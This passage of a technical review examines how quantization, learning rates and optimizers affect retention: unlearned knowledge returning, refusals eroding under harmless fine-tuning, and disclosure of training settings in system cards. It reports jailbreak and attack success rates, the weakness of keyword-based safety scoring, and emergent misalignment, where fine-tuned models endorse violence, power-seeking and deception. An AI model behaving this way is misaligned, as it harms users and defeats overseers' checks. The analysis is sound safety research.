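where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight in a group is 0.08, the step is 0.01 at 4 bits and 0.000625 at 8 bits. Suppose fine-tuning has moved a weight from 0.02 to 0.022. At 4 bits both values become 0.02, and the change is gone. At 8 bits they become 0.02 and 0.0219, so most of it survives.

Quantization changes the weights without any new training, so the curvature formula also applies to it. The same rounding error should raise the loss more in a sharper model. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping tested this in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025), using hundreds of checkpoints from six families of open models with up to 32 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training. They quantized each checkpoint to 3 or 4 bits and measured how much its loss rose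 relative to the loss before quantization.

In SmolLM3-3B, the damage from quantization rose early in training, stayed nearly level for trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant, and rose sharply once the learning rate began to decay. Rofin and colleagues found that sharpness and how much the model later forgets also jump at that point.

Earlier research attributed quantization damage to the amount of training data. To separate the effect of data from that of the learning-rate schedule, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-weight model at a constant learning rate and decayed the rate on copies of it taken at several points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. Quantization damaged all the copies to a similar degree, although some were trained on about eight times as much data as others. Under cosine schedules, however, the damage grew with the length of training.

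They also varied other settings on small models:

- A higher peak learning rate made models easier to quantize. Rates of 10⁻³ and 3 × 10⁻³ gave similar losses before quantization, but the model trained at the higher rate had a lower loss afterward.
- Stronger weight decay helped too, among models with similar losses, though less than the learning rate did.
- Averaging checkpoints from the constant-rate phase gave a higher loss than decay at full precision. At 3 bits, the averaged model beat every model with a decayed rate.

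Lower learning rates left the quantized weights closer to the originals, but the loss rose more because the loss valley was narrower. Results for sharpness-aware minimization fit the same pattern. Watts and colleagues found that after 4-bit quantization, OLMo-2-1B averaged 40.6 on ten benchmarks when they had used sharpness-aware minimization late in pretraining, and 38.9 when they had used AdamW alone.

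These experiments track only overall loss and average scores, not particular behaviors. The damage also varied between the later stages of SmolLM3's training. It fell after training on long texts, rose sharply after training on reasoning data, and fell again during instruction and preference training.

### Unlearned knowledge that comes back

Unlearning is further training that aims to make a model forget something specific, such as a copyrighted book or a person's private details. Quantization can reverse this forgetting. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested methods that combine unlearning with a constraint to preserve other knowledge. The models retained on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose before quantization, and 83 percent after 4-bit quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits changed little.

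One experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model that had memorized the Harry Potter books. Unlearning reduced the overlap between its continuations and the real text from 99.8 to 13.0. Quantizing the unlearned model to 4 bits raised the overlap to 75.6, compared with 85.3 for the original model at 4 bits.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that unlearning is vulnerable to quantization because it changes the weights so little. Developers use low learning rates for unlearning, often 10⁻⁵ or less, because small changes preserve the model's other abilities. Most weights then stay within half a quantization step of their old values, so quantization rounds them to the same numbers as before unlearning.

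Their remedy, called SURE, uses a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ but updates only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the material to forget. In the Harry Potter experiment, SURE held the overlap to 16.4 after quantization. However, when combined with another unlearning method, it cut the score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

Researchers have since proposed other remedies. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) uses LoRA for unlearning, which concentrates the change so that it is large enough to survive rounding. *KUDA* (2026) changes the model's internal representations of the unwanted knowledge. In its tests, quantizing to 8 or 4 bits did not consistently recover that knowledge, though 4-bit quantization made the models somewhat less useful.

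Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They argue that unlearning leaves the model in a narrow region where it suppresses the knowledge, and that almost any small disturbance pushes the model out. Their method simulates rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning and updates only the layers that matter most for forgetting. The table shows how closely Llama-2-7B's answers on BBC news articles match the correct ones. All the unlearned models were made with the same basic method.

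| Model | Knowledge to remove | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Original, full precision | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Original, 4-bit | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Unlearned, full precision | 27.1 | 23.1 |
| Unlearned, 4-bit | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| Unlearned with SURE, 4-bit | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Unlearned by Wang and colleagues' method, 4-bit | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| Retrained without the articles, 4-bit | 36.0 | 46.5 |

Both remedies bring the first score down to about the level of a model retrained without the articles, but they lose knowledge that the retrained model keeps. Wang and colleagues' method loses less of it than SURE. SURE reduced word-for-word reproduction of the articles slightly more (19.3 against 22.2).

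The fourth row fits the explanation by Zhang, Wang and colleagues particularly well. Unlearning had damaged the knowledge the model was meant to keep as well as the knowledge it was meant to lose. Quantization brought both back almost to the level of the quantized original model, as expected if rounding had erased most of the update. The scores could be the same if the unlearned weights lay in a narrow region and leaving it in any direction restored both kinds of knowledge. Adding random noise of the same size as the rounding error would help distinguish the two explanations, because noise doesn't return weights to their old values.

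## Effects on refusals and other safety behavior

Most of the experiments so far measured forgetting as lower benchmark scores or higher loss on old text. Refusals could behave differently, because developers usually train them late and on little data. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that chat models answered more harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction data. Other researchers have since found the same effect, but its size varies widely.

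### The same settings on different data

Much of the variation comes from the new data. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (*Unforgotten Safety*, 2025) trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests paired with refusals. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on three harmless tasks, using the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes for each. The attack success rate, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, was 66.0 percent after school math, 46.4 percent after Python programming and 6.2 percent after classifying the sentiment of movie reviews. A sentiment answer is only a label, so it gives the model little text to imitate. Lin and colleagues also found that examples with label-only answers pose less risk to general abilities.

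In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) found a similar spread among three instruction datasets. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested it on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. They measured new learning with MT-Bench, which scores answers to everyday requests from 1 to 10.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Attack success rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 14,400 | 15.96% | 3.88 |
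| Alpaca | 49,800 | 18.46% | 4.98 |
| ORCA, small sample | 15,000 | 0.0% | 4.83 |
| ORCA, large sample | 50,000 | 0.19% | 5.04 |

After training on the large ORCA sample, the model complied with one of 520 requests. It also had the highest MT-Bench score, so it didn't keep its refusals by learning less. Kim and colleagues found that ORCA resembled a public safety dataset more than the other datasets did, but the similarity was so low (0.013, where identical data score 1) that they doubted it could explain the result.

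Fine-tuning on Alpaca doesn't always weaken refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 100 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, and the model's harmfulness score went from 1.01 to 1.00. The researchers then rewrote the requests to make the model more likely to refuse them, but kept the original harmless answers. Training on rewrites that the model initially refused 6 percent of the time raised the score to 1.07, and training on rewrites that it initially refused 88 percent of the time raised it to 2.03. The experiment used one random seed. The results suggest that a model loses refusals when it learns to answer requests that look like ones it would refuse, even if the answers are harmless.

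### Learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation

Kim and colleagues argue that much of the reported damage comes from poor training settings. Their standard run followed Qi and colleagues' recipe, with AdamW, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 8 on each of two processors. They then varied the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient accumulation steps. Gradient accumulation combines the gradients of several batches into one update, so it works much like a larger batch. When a setting made learning slower, they trained for more passes through the data so that the model could learn as much.

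| Data and method (Llama-2-7B-Chat) | Attack success rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly, standard | 15.96% | 4.46 |
| Dolly, tuned settings | 4.62% | 4.89 |
| Dolly, running average of weights | 2.70% | 4.33 |
| Alpaca, standard | 18.46% | 4.98 |
| Alpaca, tuned settings | 8.08% | 4.67 |
| Alpaca, running average of weights | 3.08% | 5.38 |

On Dolly, tuning cut the number of successful requests from 83 to 24 while the MT-Bench score rose. On Alpaca the MT-Bench score fell, so reduced learning may explain part of the improvement. Small differences in MT-Bench scores probably mean little, because the paper gives two scores, 3.88 and 4.46, for what appears to be the same standard run on Dolly.

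The result agrees with the experiments on learning rate and general abilities, but the advice on batch size seems to conflict with them. Kim and colleagues found that larger batches and more accumulation protected refusals, while Joshi and colleagues found that small batches worked at least as well once the learning rate was low enough. Both could be right, because with a fixed number of passes and a fixed learning rate, a larger batch means fewer steps, which limits how far the weights can move. A lower learning rate also limits movement, so a larger batch then helps less. Kim and colleagues don't list the exact settings of their tuned runs, so readers can't work out how much each change contributed.

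Tuning the settings also helped other models. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 63.5 percent with the standard settings and 13.3 percent with the tuned ones for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and 49.0 and 18.3 percent for Phi-3. Tuning helped much less against jailbreaks, which disguise the harmful request. On a set of these, it reduced the failure rate from 58 to 49 percent for Llama, from 83 to 67 percent for Qwen and from 80 to 66 percent for Phi. The results table doesn't include the models before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how many of these failures already existed. The tuned models also scored 5 to 9 points lower on harmless prompts from the same collection.

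### What keyword scoring misses

The percentages for Llama-2-7B-Chat come from keyword matching. The scoring program counts an answer as safe if it contains any phrase from a list of about 35, including "I'm sorry", "As an", "Hello!" and "illegal". An answer that gives working instructions for a crime therefore counts as safe if it also mentions that the crime is illegal.

The program can also misclassify refusals as successful attacks. In one sample answer from Kim and colleagues, a model declines to write a guide to spreading fake news and explains why fake news does harm. The answer contains none of the listed phrases, so the program would misclassify it. Fine-tuning on Dolly could therefore raise the measured rate of successful attacks by teaching the model to decline in different words, and a method that keeps the model close to its original wording would look safer than it is.

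As a check, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful). On Dolly, the average was 1.59 with standard settings, 1.34 with tuned settings and 1.02 with weight averaging, so the ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the percentages. Alssum and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model trained to recognize unsafe answers, instead of keywords.

### Averaging the weights

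The lowest rates in the table come from an exponential moving average, which blends the weights from successive steps:

```
average ← a · average + (1 − a) · w
```

The average starts at the original model's weights. Kim and colleagues say it retains the original model's safety knowledge, but the printed rule can't do this at the settings they report. They give *a* as 0.1 in one place and 0.25 in another. Even at 0.25, the original weights' share of the average falls to a quarter after one step and to less than a millionth after ten. Copying the average back into the model at each step wouldn't help much, since it would only shorten every step by 25 percent. The program that produced the results may have a stronger effect than the printed formula would.

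A simpler experiment in the same paper is easier to interpret. Averaging the original weights with the finished model's weights brought the attack success rate below 3 percent, while the MT-Bench score stayed fairly steady. Averaging also worked in the Korean experiments, though more of the new learning was lost. Anyone who has kept the original weights can try this after training, at several mixing strengths.

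Penalizing large changes during training had far less effect. The attack success rate was 14.4 percent on Dolly and 18.5 percent on Alpaca, almost the same as without the penalty, and MT-Bench scores were lower. On Dolly, the attack success rate was 3.7 percent with LoRA and 9.6 percent with gradient clipping, which caps the size of each gradient.

### Emergent misalignment

In a 2025 paper, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to endorse violence and the pursuit of power when answering questions unrelated to programming. They named this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behavior after training on a narrow task.

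Emergent misalignment can leave refusals almost intact, so a developer who tests only refusals may miss it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and compared the result with a copy trained on secure code. The insecure-code model refused 98.1 percent of harmful requests and the secure-code model refused 99.0 percent. On a test of deception, the insecure-code model scored 26.9 percent and the secure-code model scored 50.0 percent.

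Schreiber and Goldstein then used LoRA to train copies of 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of either insecure or secure code for about 40 steps. They asked every model to complete 240 sentences, such as one about how to respond to a betrayal, and another model rated the completions from 0 to 10. They measured emergent misalignment by how much lower the insecure-code copy scored than the secure-code copy. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a statistically significant gap in both training runs.

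In the affected runs, the models usually learned the task before the gap appeared. At step 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93 percent of the insecure-coding skill in one run and all of it in the other, but had no significant gap. By step 40 it was clearly misaligned. Across seven affected runs, the last checkpoint without a significant gap had on average 93 percent of the skill, and the lowest figure was 75 percent, in a run of Qwen3-235B.

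The absence of a significant gap is a weak standard of safety. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base counted as unaffected despite a gap of 1.34 points because its scores were noisy, while a run of Qwen3-235B counted as misaligned with a gap of 1.02. Schreiber and Goldstein also chose the stopping points using the same test they used to judge them, which makes early stopping look somewhat better than it would be in practice.

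OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the final model, so Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't stop GPT-4o's training early and instead lowered the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. The gap shrank by 76.5 percent, from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7 percent of the task performance. Stopping at step 8 cuts the sum of the learning rates over the run to about a fifth of its original value, and the lower rate cuts it to 3 percent. Both remedies may work because they keep the weights from moving much further than the task requires. Schreiber and Goldstein tried only one reduced rate, so they could not tell whether small steps help in themselves.

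Early stopping failed when the training data were closer to the behavior being tested. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models scored lower on the sentence test, and no checkpoint had both 90 percent of the learning and an insignificant gap. Stopping early may also hide misalignment without preventing it. With system prompts that told the model to be malicious or evil, or that mentioned insecure code, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48 percent of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52 to 53 percent. The copy trained on secure code did so 21 to 27 percent of the time. Early stopping helped DeepSeek-V3.1 more. When told to be evil, its early-stopped copy gave misaligned answers 45 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the fully trained copy and 36 percent for the secure-code copy.

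### Why refusals might be easy to lose

Changing a model's weights seems to damage refusals more easily than other abilities. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat, its refusals disappeared at a noise level that only slightly lowered its MT-Bench score. In terms of the curvature formula, the valley around the original weights is narrower for refusals than for general helpfulness.

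The wording of refusals may contribute. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with the same four words. It also measured the output-layer gradients that different safety answers produce when Llama-3-8B is trained on them. The gradient norm was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed sentence, and 7.3 for an answer that responded naturally to the particular request. By this measure, a fixed refusal is about as unfamiliar to the model as an arbitrary sentence, and the model might learn it in the same superficial way.

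Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues trained models on each kind of answer and then continued with ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that the models answered harmfully.

| Model and safety answers | After safety training | After further fine-tuning | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed refusal | 49.3% | 74.8% | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, natural answers | 28.8% | 58.7% | 29.9 |
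| Mistral-7B, fixed refusal | 23.9% | 86.5% | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B, natural answers | 10.5% | 70.1% | 59.6 |

The models trained on natural answers ended up safer, but mostly because they started safer. In Qwen, they lost slightly more safety than the models trained on fixed refusals. The clearest evidence that natural answers reduce the loss comes from a third set of runs, on the BeaverTails dataset, where the rise was 38 points with fixed refusals and 26 with natural answers. Natural wording did not prevent most of the loss.

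### How curvature could bend a harmless update

Training on an unrelated task can weaken a model's refusals, even though its updates should rarely hit the few directions, among billions, that matter for refusals. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes that training can start in a harmless direction and then turn toward those few, because the slope of the new loss changes as the weights move.

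Let g be the gradient of the new loss at the starting weights and K the curvature of the new loss. After a short training time t (the learning rate times the number of steps), gradient descent with very small steps has moved the weights by

```
Δ ≈ −t g + ½ t² K g
```

The term −tg is the initial direction, and ½t²Kg is the bend. The argument needs three conditions:

1. The safety loss has high curvature in a few directions and almost none in the rest.
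2. The initial gradient g has almost no component in those few directions.
3. The bend Kg does have a component in them. Its size, weighted by the curvature of the safety loss, is at least γ.

Movement in the sensitive directions then grows with t², and damage grows with the square of that movement, which gives

```
damage ≳ γ² t⁴ / 8
```

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. A developer who checked refusals early in the run would see almost no change and might not expect the damage that came later.

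A model with two weights, x and y, shows the effect. Suppose both weights start at zero, the new loss is −x − xy, and the safety loss is 50y². At the start, the new loss slopes only along x, so the first step doesn't change the safety loss. Once x is positive, the new loss also falls as y rises. The table compares gradient descent with sign descent, the simplified form of Adam.

| Distance moved along x | Safety loss, gradient descent | Safety loss, sign descent |
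|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0012 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.020 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 8 |

Gradient descent follows the fourth-power law closely. Sign descent does far more damage, because it takes a full step along y even when the slope is tiny. The theorem of Springer, Lee and colleagues covers only gradient descent, and the table suggests that Adam could make the same problem worse. Nobody has tested this on a language model's refusals.

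The proof also has a gap. Its error term can be as large as a constant times t³, and t³ is larger than t⁴ for short training times, so the bound guarantees damage only if the error is small. The error is zero in the two-weight example, but nothing guarantees that it is small in a language model. The three conditions also need not hold for every dataset, so the paper's description of the damage as inevitable is too strong. The ORCA runs, which left refusals almost intact, are hard to reconcile with that description.

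The paper's experiments test only part of the argument. Springer, Lee and colleagues estimated the curvature of the safety loss in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated. This is partly a result of the method, since 100 answers with one gradient each can reveal at most 100 curved directions out of the 4,096 they tracked per weight matrix. They then calculated an overlap score for each fine-tuned model, which is essentially ΔᵀHΔ from the curvature formula. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones, but it failed for a subset of Alpaca chosen to weaken refusals. Under LoRA, it didn't track harmfulness. They didn't measure the bend or whether damage grows with the fourth power of time.

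Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked how a model's weights and safety score changed during fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B on harmful examples and called the direction in which its weights moved the "danger direction". Then they fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 Dolly examples and measured how far its weights moved in that direction. Early in training the weights moved quickly, from 0 to 6 units, but the safety score fell only from 5 to 4. Later the weights moved more slowly, but the score fell below 1.

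The late collapse resembles what the theory predicts, but the earlier movement does not. The theory predicts that movement in the sensitive directions starts near zero and speeds up, whereas Qwen3-8B moved toward danger fastest at the beginning. These measurements are more consistent with a model that tolerates some displacement and then fails abruptly than with a path that bends toward the sensitive directions. The comparison is indirect because the danger direction may not be one of the directions in which the safety loss curves most.

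### Remedies from continual learning

If lost refusals are a form of forgetting, methods designed to prevent forgetting should protect them. Alssum and colleagues tested six such methods on Llama-2-7B. Three of them store some safety examples, equal to 5 percent of the new data, and use them during fine-tuning:

- Dark experience replay (DER) penalizes changes in the model's logits on the stored examples.
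- Refresh learning mixes the stored examples into training and adds a brief unlearning step before each update.
- A-GEM compares the new task's gradient g with the gradient s of the loss on stored examples. If following g would raise that loss, it removes the conflicting part: g ← g − (gᵀs / ‖s‖²) s.

Learning without forgetting (LwF) needs no stored examples and penalizes changes in the model's internal activations on the new data. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to weights that matter for safety. MagMax is applied after training and keeps, for each weight, the larger of the changes from safety training and from the new task.

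| Method | Math: attack success rate | Math score | Code: attack success rate | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8 | 46.4% | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0 | 0.5% | 18.9 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2% | 22.0 | 0.0% | 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6 | 0.4% | 20.7 |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4 | 4.3% | 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8 | 9.3% | 14.6 |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8 | 8.7% | 8.5 |

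The methods that use stored safety examples did best. Most methods also learned slightly less than ordinary fine-tuning, but that can't explain A-GEM's result on code, where it did as well on the task and nearly eliminated harmful answers. EWC's poor result is more surprising, because its penalty is the curvature formula with one curvature value per weight. The penalty may be too crude for refusals because it ignores how weights interact, or its strength may have been set badly.

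Springer, Lee and colleagues claim that defenses based on gradients alone can't work, except for methods that keep updating their estimate of the sensitive directions. A-GEM does something close to this by recomputing the safety gradient at the current weights throughout training, so its success may fall under their exception.

All of these runs used LoRA with one learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵. Given how much Kim and colleagues gained by tuning, ordinary fine-tuning at a lower rate might have closed much of the gap.

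The ranking changed when a tenth of the new data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. On math, the attack success rate was 2.3 percent with DER and 2.7 percent with LwF, but rose to 16.6 percent with A-GEM. With a fifth of the data harmful, the rate was 55.6 percent with LwF and 3.5 percent with DER. However, with a tenth of the data harmful, the model trained with DER refused 14.4 percent of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, compared with 3.0 percent for LwF and 1.3 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. DER needed few safety examples, since cutting their number from 250 to 50 raised the attack success rate only from 2.3 to 3.5 percent.

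### Optimizer type and deliberate unlearning

Studies of refusals and emergent misalignment examine the data, the size and number of steps, and added protections, but none compares optimizers. Kim and colleagues used AdamW in every run, and neither Schreiber and Goldstein nor Springer, Lee and colleagues name their optimizer. Qu and colleagues found that optimizer mismatch does more harm when updates are stronger, which makes an effect on refusals plausible, but they measured only general abilities. The effects on refusals of keeping or resetting the optimizer's stored state, and of training without master weights, are also untested.

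The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from research on whether unlearning survives later changes to a model's weights. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same unlearning method with four optimizers to remove news articles from one 7-billion-weight model and the Harry Potter books from another. The optimizers were Sophia (which uses estimates of curvature), ordinary Adam, an 8-bit version of Adam, and a 1-bit version that keeps only the sign of each weight's update. The researchers then quantized the models to 4 bits, which can bring unlearned knowledge back.

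Before quantization, all four had removed the knowledge about equally well. Afterward, more of it returned in the models trained with Sophia and Adam than in those trained with 1-bit Adam, most of all with Sophia. Lang and colleagues conclude that unlearning is more durable when the optimizer uses cruder information about the gradient.

Step size could explain at least part of this. The 1-bit version moves every weight by the full learning rate at each step, whereas a typical Adam step is about a quarter as long when gradients are noisy. Longer steps, like a higher learning rate, make rounding less likely to undo the change, so a fair comparison would match how far the optimizers move the weights.

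Lang and colleagues favor a different explanation, based on flatness. It is easiest to see in zeroth-order optimizers, which never compute a gradient. They nudge all the weights in a random direction u, measure how the loss changes and step accordingly:

```
w ← w − η · [L(w + μu) − L(w − μu)] / (2μ) · u
```

where μ is the size of the nudge. On average, this follows the slope of a blurred loss, meaning the loss averaged over random nudges. For small μ, the blurred loss is about

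```
L(w) + ½ μ² · (sum of the curvatures of L at w)
```

so the optimizer is drawn toward flat regions, where later disturbances should do less damage. Lang and colleagues report that zeroth-order unlearning does hold up better, against both quantization and attempts to retrain the model on the removed material. But it removes the knowledge less precisely in the first place, so they propose combining it with ordinary gradient steps.

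These results don't show which optimizer a developer should use to protect existing refusals. Unlearning lasts when it moves the weights far enough that later changes don't undo it. The full-sized steps that may help 1-bit Adam's unlearning persist could also overwrite a refusal the model already has if the developer uses them in later training.

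## Whether safety documentation should report optimizer details

With each major release, developers of leading models usually publish a system card that describes the model and gives the results of safety tests. A system card could also list the settings that affect what a model retains: the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, weight decay, the number format, and whether the developer kept or reset the optimizer's state between training stages. Neither the EU AI Act nor California's law on frontier models specifically requires developers to report these settings. Current practice ranges from open-weight developers who publish nearly all of them to closed developers who summarize training in a few paragraphs.

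### What the EU and California require

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, and *Annex XI* lists its minimum contents. These include the "training methodologies and techniques", the key design choices and the reasons for them, and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". An optimizer is a training technique, so this wording seems to cover it, but the annex doesn't name the optimizer or any of its settings. The word "parameters" could mean training settings or the model's weights. The amount of detail required depends on the model's size and risk.

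Developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, have to document more, such as adaptations of the model, "including alignment and fine-tuning". A regulator could reasonably rely on that phrase to ask how a developer carried out its safety training.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for these developers, with a *Model Documentation Form* that turns the annex into fields to fill in. The sample answer for the training process field describes a model trained "via the Adam optimizer" in two stages, first on a large text corpus and then on human preferences. A developer who followed this example would disclose the optimizer for both stages, so readers could tell whether the two stages used the same one. But the example omits the learning rate, schedule, weight decay and number format, and the form has no separate fields for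 them. The recommended length of 400 words leaves enough room for all four.

Downstream providers, the companies that build products on a model, don't receive this part of the form. The table shows who can see some of its fields.

| Information | EU AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stages, techniques and design choices | On request | On request | No |
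| Reasons for the main training choices | On request | On request | No |
| Amount of computation used in training | On request, to two significant figures | On request, to the nearest power of ten | No |
| How the developer cleaned and filtered the data | On request | On request | Yes |
| Which earlier models the developer fine-tuned | On request | On request | Yes |

A company that wants to fine-tune a model can learn how the model's developer filtered the training data, but not which optimizer the developer used. The authorities don't receive this information automatically either. To get it, the AI Office must send a request stating the legal basis and purpose, and it can ask only for what it strictly needs. It must then protect trade secrets.

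California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) focuses on catastrophic risks, and the California Assembly's analysis of the bill described its approach as "very light-touch". According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, developers must publish a framework for managing those risks and transparency reports that summarize a model's capabilities, intended uses, risk assessments, outside evaluations and safeguards. Training settings aren't on that list. A developer that tested whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning could report the results as part of its risk assessment without having to list its optimizer settings.

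### What developers publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. The section on training data and process is about one page, and most of it describes where the data came from and how Anthropic filtered them. It also states that the model went through post-training and fine-tuning to bring its behavior in line with Anthropic's published values. The section does not specify the optimizer, schedule, weight decay or number format, or mention the optimizer's state.

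Anthropic does report other facts about training in the card, including a review of training data for cheating and of how often the model showed awareness of being graded, so it treats some details of training as relevant to safety. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the card's summary of training for the next version, Fable 5.2. The article *Behold Mythos!* lists the number of weights, the architecture, the training data and the training methods of the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

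OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has about one page on model data and training, and dozens of pages on alignment and on monitoring the model's reasoning. To comply with EU rules, OpenAI separately publishes the *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, where it reports the amount of text by ticking a box for "more than 10 trillion tokens", the top range on the form.

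Open-weight developers tend to publish far more. In its 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek named AdamW as the optimizer and gave its decay factors, the weight decay of 0.1, and the learning rate at each phase of pretraining. It also reported doing most of the heavy calculations in 8 bits, keeping the master weights at 32 bits, and storing Adam's two moments in bf16. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 named the optimizer as MuonClip, a variant of Muon, and gave the learning rate schedule and weight decay. For OLMo 3, the research institute Ai2 released its training code, data and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can look up settings that a written report might leave out.

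Much of the research on retention depends on this openness. Rofin and colleagues could relate sharpness to the learning rate in five models only because the developers had published checkpoints and schedules. Watts and colleagues could test sharpness-aware minimization on a model with 1 billion weights because Ai2 had released an OLMo-2 checkpoint from before the final decay. Outsiders can't run either experiment on a model whose developer publishes only a system card.

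The best-known measure of openness includes little about these settings. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on 100 indicators. Of the 34 about how a company builds a model, three concern training methods: whether the company discloses all the training stages, describes the objective of each stage, and releases code for training and running the model. There are indicators for carbon emissions and water use but none for the optimizer, although a company that releases its training code would reveal it. Another indicator is whether the company discloses the quantization of the model it serves to customers.

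The index also shows that many companies are far from disclosing optimizer settings. Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports a mean score of 41 out of 100 across 13 companies, down 17 points in a year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Only 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent the year before.

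A company can publish its training settings and still receive a low total, as DeepSeek did when it scored 32 despite having published the details of its optimizer. The total covers data sources, labor practices, usage policies and much else, so a company could raise its score substantially without disclosing how it updates the weights.

### Reasons to report the settings

The arguments in the rest of this section are analysis based on the experiments, except those attributed to a named developer or researcher.

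One reason to report optimizer settings is that tests of a finished model don't show how further training will change it. The AdamW version of OLMo-2-1B scored slightly higher on benchmarks than the version Watts and colleagues trained with sharpness-aware minimization, but it lost more ability after instruction fine-tuning. Naming the optimizer would have given a buyer who saw only the benchmark scores a reason to look further. Nobody has made the same comparison for how well refusals survive fine-tuning.

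Developers who fine-tune an open model have a more practical need to know its pretraining optimizer, because using it again usually reduces forgetting, at least in models pretrained with AdamW. In the Kimi K2 report, Moonshot AI recommends fine-tuning the model with Muon because it was pretrained with Muon, a disclosure that takes little effort and saves users several test runs.

Users also need to know which number formats a developer has tested. Suppose a developer uses unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge, tests the model at 16 bits, and releases the weights. Many users will quantize the model to 4 bits to fit it on cheaper hardware. In experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, quantizing to 4 bits brought back most of the unlearned knowledge. If the developer disclosed that it had tested only the 16-bit version, users would know that the removal might not hold in theirs.

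Researchers need to know the training settings to check claims about safety training. The transparency index has an indicator for whether outsiders can reproduce a company's risk evaluations, which it defines as access to the code and prompts. That access lets outsiders repeat a test on the same model but not the training that produced it, so they can't check a claim that refusals last longer when taught one way than another. Training settings can determine the result of such a comparison. When Joshi and colleagues reran published comparisons with different learning rates and batch sizes, most of the reported difference in forgetting disappeared.

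Academic papers often omit optimizer details too. Kim and colleagues, for example, didn't list the tuned settings that preserved the model's refusals. A rule that applied only to companies would leave much of the evidence on retention hard to reproduce.

A disclosure has to be exact to be useful. The same weight decay setting has very different effects in different versions of AdamW, and the same Muon learning rate can produce steps of different lengths. The developer should therefore name the software and version, or give the update rule.

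The developer should also take the values from the training program's records, because the program may not do what the developer intended. For example, if Raj and colleagues had filled in a form from memory, they would have listed the old embedding rows as frozen while weight decay was still shrinking them.

### Objections

**Testing the final model may be enough.** Customers who can only send requests to a closed model can't change its weights. According to TrustList's software directory page *GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for that model. The developer of a closed model can test it again after training a new version. OpenAI does this for jailbreaks, using regression tests to check whether GPT-6 Astra resists attacks that succeeded in earlier rounds of testing.

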